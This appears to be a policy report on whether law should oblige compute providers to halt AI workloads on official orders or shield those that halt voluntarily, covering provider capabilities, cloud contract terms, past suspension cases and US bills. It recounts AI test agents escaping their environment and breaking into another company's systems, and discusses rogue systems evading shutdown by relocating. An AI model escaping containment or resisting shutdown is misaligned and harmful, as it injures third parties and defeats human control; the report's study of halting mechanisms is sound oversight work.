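# Mandatory suspension duties versus permissive safe harbors for compute providers

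## What compute providers can stop, and the two ways the law could use them

Many companies that build or use advanced AI rent the computers it runs on from compute providers, such as cloud companies, firms that rent out GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) and data-center operators. A workload is a computing job that a provider runs for a customer, such as training a model or serving it to users. Because the provider controls the machines, or at least their electricity supply, it can often halt a workload that the customer cannot or will not stop.

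Lawmakers could require providers to halt a workload when a public authority orders it, or they could let providers decide and protect them from lawsuits if they halt one. Lawmakers could also enact both rules.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 that illustrates the problem. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. The agents got out of their test environment, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's defenses ended the intrusion before anyone there knew its source, and OpenAI traced it to the agents four days later. No law written for AI governed the response.

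### Cloud companies, GPU rental firms and landlords

How selectively a provider can cut off a customer's computing depends on what it rents out. A large cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, runs most of the layers beneath a customer's software. Sara Ann Brackett's issue brief on cloud security for the Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, lists processing power, storage, activity logs and the service that controls who and what may log in. Because it controls these layers, the company can suspend the account, which stops everything the customer runs there. It can also revoke credentials, the passwords and keys that give people and programs access. It can close the network connection, which isolates the machines but keeps them running and leaves evidence in place for investigators. Or it can shut down particular servers and leave the customer's others running.

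A GPU rental firm offers AI chips with fewer services around them than a large cloud provides. If it rents out virtual machines (software-defined slices of a server), it has much the same controls as a large cloud. If it rents out whole physical servers, the customer usually controls the operating system and the logins inside it, and the firm can only disconnect the server from the network or turn it off. Brackett adds that the newer AI-focused clouds may lack the mature security operations of the established companies. Controls are of little use if nobody on shift knows when to use them.

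A colocation landlord rents out floor space, electricity and cooling, and its tenants bring their own servers. The landlord knows who signed the lease and how much power each rack (a cabinet of servers) draws, but it normally has no login to the machines and no list of the people who use them. It can cut the power to a rack, disconnect a network line if it supplies one, or in the extreme case shut down the building. If the tenant is itself a cloud or GPU rental firm, one rack may hold the work of many customers, and the landlord cannot tell which machine is running the dangerous job. The tenant could suspend the one customer responsible, but the landlord can stop that customer only by cutting off others as well.

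Cutting power also has limited effect. Perez names six sites at which someone could halt a running agent: the model, the agent's connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different firms often control the program's server and the model's servers. If a provider turns off only the program's server, the model keeps running for its other users, and the customer may start the program again on another machine. A power cut may corrupt the logs that investigators need, and it cannot recall messages the agent has already sent or restore records it has already changed. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, accordingly proposes escalating responses to an AI that works against human control. The first is targeted isolation, with denial of computing infrastructure in the middle.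 The last is shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, for cases so grave that catastrophic side effects would be acceptable.

### Four roles, and the data behind them

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what governments might ask of compute providers, and it describes four roles. As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft and attack. As a record keeper, it stores information on who used how much computing power. As a verifier, it checks who the customer is and whether the workload matches what the customer declared. As an enforcer, it restricts or withdraws access. Banks already do comparable work under anti-money-laundering rules.

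Heim and colleagues separate verification from enforcement, because a provider may have to act on information from elsewhere, such as police intelligence. This separation matters when choosing between obligation and protection. If the law obliges providers to obey orders, an authority judges that a workload is dangerous and the provider halts it. A law that only protects providers that act on their own leaves that judgment to them, and the protection will achieve little if they cannot tell a dangerous workload from a harmless one.

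A provider can learn a good deal about a customer's computing without opening the customer's files. Billing records show which chips a customer rented, how many, and for how long. Measurements across a cluster, a group of linked machines, show how much electricity the machines draw and how much data passes between them. Some providers also record how busy each chip is. In six interviews, providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect such technical data already, to tune their services. But providers generally design their systems so that they cannot inspect customers' code or training data.

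These records allow a fair estimate of a workload's type and size. When a developer trains a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate, the traffic between machines follows set patterns, and little of it goes out to the internet. When a model is serving users, questions and answers flow in and out all the time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) estimates size by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of active seconds and the number of chips. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform about 10²⁵ operations if they run at 40 percent of that peak for 30 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

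Automatic classification is less settled. Software trained on a public MIT dataset of more than 3,000 workloads distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this accuracy would carry over to commercial data centers, because the researchers had generated most of the workloads themselves on a few types of machine. Even a 5 percent error rate could be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer can also disguise a workload by changing its pattern, though this reduces performance somewhat.

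Even better classifiers would not show whether a workload is dangerous, because its type and size don't determine that. A large training run may be legitimate, and an agent that attacks other computers may need only a few chips. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether providers could detect misuse from unusually heavy use of a finished model, for instance to search for software flaws, and finds it uncertain that such use would stand out. In an emergency, useful evidence seems more likely to come from a victim's complaint or an authority than from the provider's own usage measurements.

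Heim and colleagues rate account suspension as highly feasible, and providers do it routinely. They judge that a provider cannot cut off one particular model wherever it runs without looking at customer code or data. A provider can turn off the servers that carry a suspect workload once someone has identified them, but if it were ordered to "stop model X", it would not know which servers to turn off.

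Legal authority lagged behind technical capability. Heim and colleagues concluded that the US government would need new authority before it could use providers to halt training runs or deployed models. They wanted formal rules on when to deny access, channels for providers and regulators to communicate, and a process for appeals. They also flagged that Google builds data centers for its own AI, and that other frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) have close financial ties to their cloud suppliers. These interests give providers a reason to overlook problems with the models they host.

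### Knowing the customer

A provider can target a halt more easily if it knows who is behind the account. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government adapt the know-your-customer rule from banking. Above a set amount of computing power, providers would have to verify a customer's identity, keep records, report high-risk customers and deny access to customers the government names. Part of their argument was that a provider can shut off remote access at any time, whereas a country that relies on export controls cannot recall a chip once it has been exported.

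President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 took up part of the idea, for foreign customers only, and the Commerce Department proposed rules to carry it out. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025 (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Proposals have since become stricter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require providers to refuse large-scale computing power to anyone they have not verified.

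The main objection to such checks concerns privacy. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, has argued that they conflict with privacy rules, among others. Heim and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their scheme covers only the few companies that rent enough computing power to build frontier models, and European data protection law restricts information about companies far less than information about individuals. This answer works for training but is weaker for agents, because a dangerous agent may belong to a small customer well below any threshold.

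### What the work of 2025 and 2026 has added

Later work has mostly tested how far a provider's reach extends. Ansari sorted twenty ways of governing computing hardware by technical readiness. Billing records are usable now, but classifying workloads still requires customers' cooperation, and no published study has measured how often detection by power consumption raises a false alarm. Billing records also cover only the provider's own machines, not those a customer owns, and a customer can split its work among several providers or countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes to address splitting with a platform on which providers share information, alongside usage reports to the government twice a year. That might work for limits on a customer's total use, but it would not help anyone find an agent while it is misbehaving.

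*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) turns from training models to running finished ones. The same companies often do both, so in principle the same obligations could apply. But a provider that once had to check a few customers with long training runs would now have to check a very large number of small requests, many of them generated by other programs. The obligations would not cover some models at all, because developers publish open-weight models for anyone to download, and the smaller ones run on a personal computer.

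Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) make a similar distinction in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They consider it technically fairly straightforward to shut down an AI system that runs only in data centers. But they say that finding out where a rogue system is running could be very difficult or effectively impossible, and they are unsure whether anyone could stop one that had spread across personal computers.

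National law also has less reach when projects can move abroad. Heim and colleagues warned that rules in one country would push risky projects toward places with less scrutiny. How much this matters in an emergency probably depends on the workload. A training run on tens of thousands of linked chips cannot relocate overnight because few sites could take it, but a small agent might restart on another continent within minutes.

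The provider's switch is still useful despite these problems, but they suggest that somebody has to prepare it in advance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular exercises in which AI companies, providers and agencies rehearse an emergency. Perez reviewed about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found that when an agent was involved and nobody stopped it, what was missing was usually the technical capacity to stop it, and less often the legal authority. Two language models coded the incidents, and whether someone could have stopped one is a matter of judgment, so the finding deserves some caution. Perez also surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found none in force that covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, though the survey did not include general laws on critical infrastructure or electricity. Perez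 goes further than recommending exercises, and proposes a duty to maintain the capacity to stop a dangerous system at each site, an emergency power for an authority to order halts by the firms that control the infrastructure, and access for authorities and independent evaluators to the evidence needed to justify a halt. Further safeguards would apply if a halt failed. Orders would name the activity, limit disruption to other users, give reasons and expire unless renewed.

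### Obligation and protection as separate choices

Discussions of AI "kill switches" tend to run several legal rules together. Four terms keep them apart.

- A *suspension duty* is a legal obligation to halt a workload when a competent authority orders it, with a penalty for refusal. A competent authority is a public body with the legal power to give that order.
- A *preparedness duty* is a legal obligation to be able to halt a workload quickly, whether or not anyone ever orders it.
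- A *safe harbor* is legal protection from claims for a provider that chooses to halt a workload in good faith.
- *Compliance immunity* is legal protection from claims for a provider that halts a workload because an authority ordered it to.

A provider can stop a workload that was not dangerous (a wrongful halt) or leave a dangerous one running (a missed halt). Suspension duties aim to prevent missed halts. After a wrongful halt, the protections move the loss from the provider to the customer, unless the state agrees to pay. Neither protection, as defined here, covers a provider that leaves a workload running and then faces a claim from the victims.

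A legislature can therefore decide separately whether a provider must halt and who bears the loss if the halt was wrong, which gives four combinations.

| Combination | Must the provider halt on an authority's order? | Who bears the customer's loss from a wrongful halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | The provider, unless its contract or general law excuses it |
| Duty only | Yes, or pay a penalty | The provider, unless its contract or general law excuses it |
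| Protection only | No | The customer |
| Both | Yes, or pay a penalty | The customer |

Even in the "duty only" row, a provider may have some protection, because courts in many countries excuse a breach of contract that a lawful order made unavoidable. But the provider has to raise that defense after a customer has sued, and the defense may fail if the order is invalid. Compliance immunity settles the question in advance. The "both" row is ambiguous, since a statute can combine a suspension duty with compliance immunity and still offer no safe harbor to a provider that acts before any order arrives. A statute can add a preparedness duty to any of the four rows.

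### A test case: an agent and a hospital

Suppose a group of hospitals tells a cloud company that machines at its IP addresses are trying thousands of stolen passwords on a patient-record system. The company traces the traffic to one customer, which runs an AI agent on those machines. Nobody answers the customer's emergency number. The company suspects an attack but cannot be sure, because hospitals also hire security firms to test their defenses this way. The same account runs an appointment system for several clinics.

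No authority has given an order yet, so the company can let the agent run all morning without breaching a suspension duty. A preparedness duty does apply. If the company has no means of isolating the agent quickly, it is already in breach, even if the traffic turns out to be an authorized test. Compliance immunity does not apply, because there is no order to comply with. Only a safe harbor changes the company's position at nine o'clock. If the company cuts the agent off in good faith and the customer proves to be a legitimate tester, the safe harbor prevents the customer from recovering its losses from the company. It does not require the company to cut the agent off. Without a safe harbor, the company must rely on whatever right to suspend its contract gives it.

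At noon the competent authority orders the company to halt the agent. Under a suspension duty, the company must comply or pay a penalty even if it doubts the evidence, though it may be able to seek review. If it complies and the authority was wrong, compliance immunity protects it. If the law contains only a safe harbor, the order amounts to a request. The company may refuse, and if it agrees, the halt is still voluntary and the safe harbor applies.

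A drafting problem arises when a company suspends more than the order covers. If the order names the agent but the company suspends the whole account because that is quicker, the clinics lose their appointment bookings. Compliance immunity would probably not cover that loss, because the company can hardly claim that the authority ordered it. A safe harbor might, if a court accepts that the company acted in good faith. If the company had no way to separate the agent from the appointment system, it has a better case that obeying the order required the wider suspension, but a careful statute would make that explicit.

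A colocation landlord given the same order can obey only by cutting power to a rack, which also stops the work of customers who have nothing to do with the agent. If the landlord were immune only from claims by the agent's owner, those other customers could still sue.

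## Cutting off customers under contract, without a duty or a shield

At nine o'clock, before any order arrives, the cloud company in the hospital example has only its contract to rely on. The case for a safe harbor depends on the assumption that a contract is not enough, and that providers will leave dangerous workloads running because they fear lawsuits from the customers they cut off. Evidence on this comes from the standard terms that large clouds publish and from recent cases in which several providers cut off prominent customers.

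### What the published terms allow

Amazon's AWS (2026) and Google Cloud (2026) both updated their standard terms in June 2026. The subscription agreement Microsoft still posts for its Azure cloud is dated March 2019. All three contracts let the provider suspend a customer quickly, but on different grounds.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety grounds | AWS reasonably determines that the use poses a security risk to its services or any third party | Google reasonably believes it must protect its services or other customers, or the customer breaks the rules on use | The customer breaks the acceptable use policy or other terms |
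| Notice | At the moment of suspension | 24 hours to correct a policy violation; none on the protective ground | In advance, unless Microsoft reasonably believes it must act immediately |
| Extent | All or part of the service | All or part, until the problem is resolved | The minimum necessary part, while the need lasts |
| Limit on damages | 12 months' fees, and nothing for unavailability | 12 months' fees, and nothing for lost revenue or profits | 12 months' fees, and nothing for business interruption or lost profits |

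AWS has the widest discretion. An email counts as notice from the moment AWS sends it, so AWS can warn a customer and cut it off at the same time. AWS can also end the contract immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", so a request from an official with no power to order a halt could still give AWS a contractual reason for one.

Read literally, Google's terms let it skip the 24-hour waiting period whenever a customer violates the acceptable use policy. A separate clause allows immediate suspension if the customer breaches certain restrictions, and one of these bans using the service in violation of the policy. A court might resist this literal reading, since it would leave the waiting period with no purpose.

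These differences matter most when the provider turns out to be wrong. Suppose the agent in the hospital example belongs to an authorized security tester. AWS would probably still have had the right to suspend it, because thousands of login attempts against a hospital are reasonable grounds for seeing a risk to a third party. Google and Microsoft would have a weaker case. Their policy grounds require an actual violation, and an authorized test may not be one. Google's protective ground covers only its own services and customers, so it would not apply if the hospital used another cloud. Microsoft would also have to leave the clinics' appointment system running if it could suspend the agent separately.

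Providers have begun adding AI provisions to these terms, though no statute requires it. Microsoft warns that it may immediately suspend a customer that uses Azure facial recognition for an American police department. In October 2024 Google Cloud added a clause on abuse of its generative AI services. Under the clause, automated tools flag suspicious use, and Google may record the customer's prompts to check it. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, found that a September revision lets Google terminate a contract immediately for a serious breach that the customer cannot cure. According to an automated ConductAtlas summary, Google extended its use restrictions to AI agents in October. If the summary is right, a customer whose agent breaks the restrictions risks immediate suspension.

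### What the customer could recover

A customer that proves wrongful suspension would still collect little under the standard terms. AWS accepts no liability for unavailability beyond service credits (small refunds for downtime), and a suspended customer does not earn those. The customer also owes fees for the suspension period, though AWS may choose not to bill them. Under Google's or Microsoft's terms, a customer might recover direct losses, such as the cost of renting replacement servers at short notice, up to the liability cap.

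The cap rises with the customer's spending, so it protects the provider less against a frontier developer than against a small firm. Frontier developers also may not be on standard terms. Google's terms do not apply to customers that signed a separate offline agreement, and large buyers commonly negotiate their own. The published terms are therefore a good guide to the position of a small customer with a rogue agent, but a much weaker guide for a frontier training run.

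Local law can also override the limits on liability. For customers in the European Union, AWS's caps and exclusions do not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. Because every suspension is deliberate, a customer might argue that one without a contractual right is willful misconduct. An honest mistake about the facts should normally be a good defense, but the provider would have to argue it afterward, under whichever national law governs the contract.

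A cap on damages also doesn't prevent a court from ordering the provider to reconnect the customer. Google's terms expressly allow both sides to seek such an order, called an injunction. AWS's American contracts send most disputes to arbitration, but the arbitrator can grant an injunction too. In an emergency, a provider may worry more about an injunction than about damages, because the dangerous workload would start again.

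### Parler and the refused injunction

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, tried to obtain such an order in January 2021. It ran on AWS and moderated its users' posts lightly. *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that AWS told Parler several times, starting in November 2020, that users' posts broke its acceptable use policy. Parler did not deny this, but said it was working on the problem. On January 9, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS announced that it would suspend the service, and it did so at the end of the next day.

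Parler sued at once. It claimed that AWS had broken the contract, interfered with its business relationships and violated antitrust law by favoring Twitter. To win an injunction before trial, a plaintiff in an American court generally has to show that it will probably win the case, that it will suffer harm that money cannot repair without the injunction, and that fairness and the public interest support the order.

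In the *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), Judge Barbara Rothstein of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to make AWS restore Parler's service. She found very little evidence of any anticompetitive arrangement between AWS and Twitter. Parler argued that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach, but the judge disagreed because other clauses let AWS suspend or terminate immediately and Parler had not denied being in breach. The interference claim failed for much the same reason. Parler had also conceded that money could compensate for much of its loss, and the judge rejected the argument that the public interest favored making AWS host violent content so soon after the Capitol riot.

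Parler could continue its suit after the ruling, according to *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021). Parler dropped the federal case in March and filed a new one in state court. By then it was back online with another host, after about five weeks offline.

The decision shows that an American court will enforce a broad suspension clause even when the suspension threatens the customer's survival. But the contract question was easy because Parler did not deny the violations, whereas an authorized security tester would deny violating the terms. AWS has also narrowed one of the rights it relied on, immediate termination for misuse. Its current terms allow this only if the customer cannot remedy the problem or has not done so within 30 days of suspension. AWS can still suspend a customer immediately, which is the power a provider needs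 in an emergency.

### Kiwi Farms

Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks that flood them with traffic, blocked the forum Kiwi Farms on September 3, 2022. It withdrew protection and delivery services more than computing, since it did not host the forum. Forum users had organized harassment campaigns, and one target, the streamer Clara Sorrenti, led a public campaign for Cloudflare to drop the site.

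Three days before the block, Cloudflare had argued against such decisions in a published policy. It compared its security services to a utility and reported that, after it dropped two earlier sites, authoritarian governments increasingly asked it to drop human rights organizations too. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced the block, citing an immediate threat to human life and saying that the legal process was moving too slowly to address it. The forum's owner, Joshua Moon, complained that Cloudflare had acted without any discussion. No lawsuit against Cloudflare appears to have followed, and the forum came back online through other suppliers, with interruptions.

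Prince's explanation gives some support for a suspension duty, since Cloudflare would have preferred a public authority to decide. But there is little reason in it to think that fear of being sued by the customer was holding the company back. Cloudflare's stated worry was about precedent, and a safe harbor would not remove that worry.

### Nayara Energy

Microsoft's suspension of Nayara Energy in July 2025 went worse for the provider. Nayara is an Indian oil refiner about 49 percent owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned it on July 18, and on July 22 Microsoft cut off services including its email and Teams. Nayara said it had received no notice. It asked the Delhi High Court to order the services restored, arguing that it had paid for them and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored them about eight days after the cut-off,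 before the court had ruled on the merits, and the case ended.

There was no judgment, so it is unclear whether Microsoft would have lost. But it faced a real risk of a local injunction, and a provider cannot always avoid that risk by choosing a favorable court in its contract. Under Google Cloud's *Regional Modifications*, Indian law governs claims by Indian customers, and the courts of New Delhi hear them. AWS's Indian contracts provide for arbitration in New Delhi, and either side may ask a court for an injunction to protect its intellectual property or other proprietary rights.

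A safe harbor might not have helped Microsoft either. EU sanctions law already protects companies that withhold resources from a sanctioned firm in good faith, unless they were negligent, but an Indian court does not have to apply that protection. An American safe harbor for halting AI workloads would have the same limit whenever the customer could sue abroad.

### The Israeli military unit

In August 2025 *The Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing a very large volume of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company commissioned an outside review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defense ministry.

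The cut-off came seven weeks after the first report. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data center within days of that report. No lawsuit by the ministry has become public, and Microsoft kept other business with the Israeli military.

Smith said the review had relied on Microsoft's own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. Microsoft had a contractual right to act well before August. It learned what it needed to know from journalists, and legal protection would not have given it that information sooner.

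### No known case of a dangerous AI workload

No public case from 2025 or 2026 has come to light in which a compute provider halted a customer's AI workload or agent because the system itself was dangerous. The Israeli case comes closest, but Microsoft disabled AI services there because it objected to how people were using them. In the July 2026 incident, Hugging Face stopped the intruding agents with its own defenses. AI developers do ban people who misuse their models, but they are controlling their own products.

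Providers may already have cut off AI agents without the public knowing. They routinely suspend accounts for spam, fraud and hacking, and they rarely publish the details. A provider that cut off a hacking agent might record it as ordinary abuse without knowing that an AI was involved. For now, though, the argument about how providers would behave in an AI emergency has to rest on analogies.

### Would a safe harbor be redundant?

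The argument that a safe harbor would be redundant is strong for a large American cloud provider dealing with an ordinary customer. The provider can suspend service at once, it owes little if it was wrong, and the best-known attempt to force a provider to restore service failed. Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act is also close to a safe harbor for content, since it protects online services that restrict access in good faith to material they consider objectionable. It is unclear whether this protection extends to stopping a running program, because the statute is about material.

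However, the provider acted in all four cases, so they cannot show how often providers left a harmful customer online because their lawyers advised caution. Such decisions seldom become public. Cloudflare, AWS and Microsoft also have large legal departments, and a small GPU rental firm might give in to a threatening letter that Amazon would ignore. Internal records of suspensions that providers considered and rejected would be much better evidence, but nobody appears to have collected them.

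The clearest gap in contractual protection is claims by people who never signed the contract. If the company in the hospital example suspends the whole account, a patient of the clinics may miss urgent treatment. The caps do not bind the clinics or the patient unless they have their own contracts with the provider. Courts in the United States and England are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to those outside a contract, so many claims by the clinics would fail, but a claim for physical injury would be more serious.

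Some contracts pass this risk back to the customer through an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses from third-party claims. AWS's covers claims concerning the customer's use of the service, which might include a claim by the clinics. Google's does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Google's own breach, so it could be unavailable if Google had no right to suspend. Microsoft's covers intellectual property claims and violations of the acceptable use policy, so it would not help if the customer had violated nothing. An indemnity is worth only what the customer can pay, and the owner of a rogue agent may have little money.

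Contracts also cannot bind regulators. A competition authority could still investigate a cloud company that cut off a rival AI developer, and a privacy regulator could object if the company searched customer data before deciding. The search might also break the contract. AWS promises not to access customer content except to run its services or comply with the law, whereas Google reserves a right to review customer data when it investigates a policy violation. A provider with terms like AWS's may therefore be freer to cut a customer off than to check the customer's data first, which could make wrongful suspensions more likely.

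A safe harbor would add most where these gaps are widest: injuries to third parties, orders to reconnect, reasonable checks before a halt, and negotiated contracts with weak suspension rights. It could also help a colocation landlord, whose lease binds its tenant but not the tenant's customers. A legislature could cover those situations but exclude ordinary contract claims, which the provider has already limited. Part of the burden would then fall on injured third parties, who would lose a claim they now have even though they never agreed to any cap.

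## American bills: from a duty on cloud operators to orders aimed at developers

A contract can let a provider stop a workload but rarely requires it to. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener on the most capable AI models. One section would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off their biggest customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The main American proposals since then have placed their obligations on developers and given compute providers only a minor role.

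### What SB 1047 asked of computing clusters

The enrolled text, the version both houses passed, defined a computing cluster as a set of machines linked by a fast data-center network that could train AI and had a peak capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that capacity would take 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, so only the largest providers would have had a cluster that met the definition.

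The duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which at first meant one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. The operator then had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the cluster for, and assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model. It also had to log the internet addresses from which the customer managed its machines, keep all these records for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request. The operator had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of whatever the customer was using to train or operate models.

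The Attorney General could seek up to $50,000 for a first violation of these duties and up to $100,000 for each later one, with a $10 million cap on related violations. These are small sums for such businesses. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips brings in $50,000 in 15 minutes.

SB 1047 gave nobody the power to order a cluster operator to use its shutdown capability on a customer. The Attorney General could sue over a violation and ask a court for an injunction, which might have stopped a developer from using a dangerous model. The operator had no duty to halt a customer on its own judgment, and the bill didn't protect it if it did. In this report's terms, SB 1047 imposed a preparedness duty on compute providers but no suspension duty, and it gave them no safe harbor or compliance immunity. If the cloud company in the hospital example was large enough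 for the bill to apply, it would have had a working shutdown capability, but its contract would have been the same as before.

Developers also had to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies they controlled. Wiener had narrowed this duty after developers of open-weight models objected that they could not recall copies other people had downloaded. But the duty on cluster operators applied to any model under the customer's control, whoever had developed it, so it was the one part of the bill that could have helped to stop a copy its developer did not control.

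### The veto and SB 53

The public argument over SB 1047 was mostly about developers' liability and the future of open-weight models. OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter, arguing that frontier AI was a matter for Congress and that a state law could drive companies out of California. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

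Newsom mentioned the companies that supply computing power when he summarized the bill in his veto message, but his objections were not about them. He thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection does apply to the cluster duty, because a dangerous agent may need only a few chips, but it supports lowering the threshold at least as much as it supports having no duty.

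Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without any duty on compute providers. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. It gives no official the power to halt a model. Other states have moved in the same direction. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. A requirement to publish a framework is much easier to enact than a shutdown power, but it does little to help a hospital during an attack.

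### Two federal bills of July 2026

Two bipartisan bills introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 would create the power that California's laws lacked. One is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's page for the bill, *US HB9925* (2026), lists three sponsors from each party. Most of the bill concerns safety frameworks and independent audits, and section 8 deals with emergency orders. The other is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

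| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency |
| Trigger | A present or impending risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | An incident that has already happened, such as loss of control, resistance to shutdown, or unintended behavior that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
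| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developed with computing power that would cost over $100 million to rent |
| Who must obey | The developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly takes part with them | A company that operates the model, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before |
| What an order can halt | Training, release and internal use, wholly or in part | Running the model and access to it; the bill does not list training |
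| Duration | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days for a final one, renewable | No expiry date |
| Maximum fine | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The FRONTIER Act might not apply to an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Act covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but the Secretary would also have to conclude that the attack threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in property, and an intrusion into one company's systems may not. The Secretary could issue a provisional order before any harm occurred, since it needs only a preliminary determination, and could skip advance notice to the developer if the danger was too close.

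The AI Kill Switch Act has a much lower bar. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes a model pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, whether or not anyone is hurt. However, the incident must take place outside structured testing, and OpenAI could argue that it was testing its agents. That exclusion seems not to apply, because the bill defines red-teaming, at least, as taking place in a controlled environment, and agents inside another company's systems have left it. A clause covering agents that escape during a test would remove the doubt.

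The bill's publicity also doesn't match its text. Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill lets the Secretary give an order only after a covered incident has occurred.

The bills also differ on preparation. The AI Kill Switch Act combines a preparedness duty with a suspension duty. Homeland Security would have to make rules requiring companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts, or shut it down entirely. Failure to maintain this ability could cost a company $2 million a day, even if no order came. In writing the rules, the department would have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model down or moving services that depend on it to a backup. After an order, the company would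 have to preserve the model and its activity records, and the department would have to verify compliance. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of these rules, so a developer could receive a valid order and have no quick way to comply.

The sponsors argue for new powers partly on the grounds that the government has had to improvise without them. According to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government had therefore already found a way to stop a cooperative, well-known developer. The July FRONTIER Act would prevent such workarounds. Under that bill, any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8, unless another law expressly refers to that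 section. The AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to it. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, Homeland Security's orders could be unenforceable when they responded to an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Whether an order would bind a cloud host

One clause of the FRONTIER Act could cover a cloud company that only hosts a developer's model. An emergency order binds the developer, its affiliates, and their successors and assigns. The clause extends the order to any other person who has "actual notice of the order" and "acts in concert or participation" with any of them in the suspended activity. That person faces the same fine of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

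This wording closely follows the American federal court rule that extends injunctions to outsiders in "active concert or participation" with the defendant. Judges have disagreed about how the rule applies to internet companies. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a website operator was not bound by an injunction against people who had posted defamatory statements there, because it had only left the posts up. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a federal judge in New York held that Cloudflare was bound by an order against a music piracy site. Cloudflare argued that its service was automatic and that the site would stay online without it, but the judge found that continuing to serve the site after learning of the order was enough.

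A cloud company that runs a suspended model for its developer looks more like Cloudflare than like the website operator. It supplies the chips and electricity for every answer the model gives. The bill also omits the word "active", which arguably makes its clause broader than the court rule. A court would therefore probably hold that the host is bound once it knows of the order, at least when the named developer is its customer. The case against a colocation landlord is weaker, especially if the developer rents from a cloud company that rents from the landlord. But a landlord that knew which rack ran the model would take a risk by keeping the power on.

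However, the host might not know about the order. An order takes effect when the Secretary serves it on the developer, and section 8 doesn't require anyone to tell the developer's cloud provider. The Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a provisional order could run for its full 45 days without the host hearing of it. If a developer is unwilling to stop its model, or has lost control of it, officials would presumably contact the host themselves, but it would be safer to require them to.

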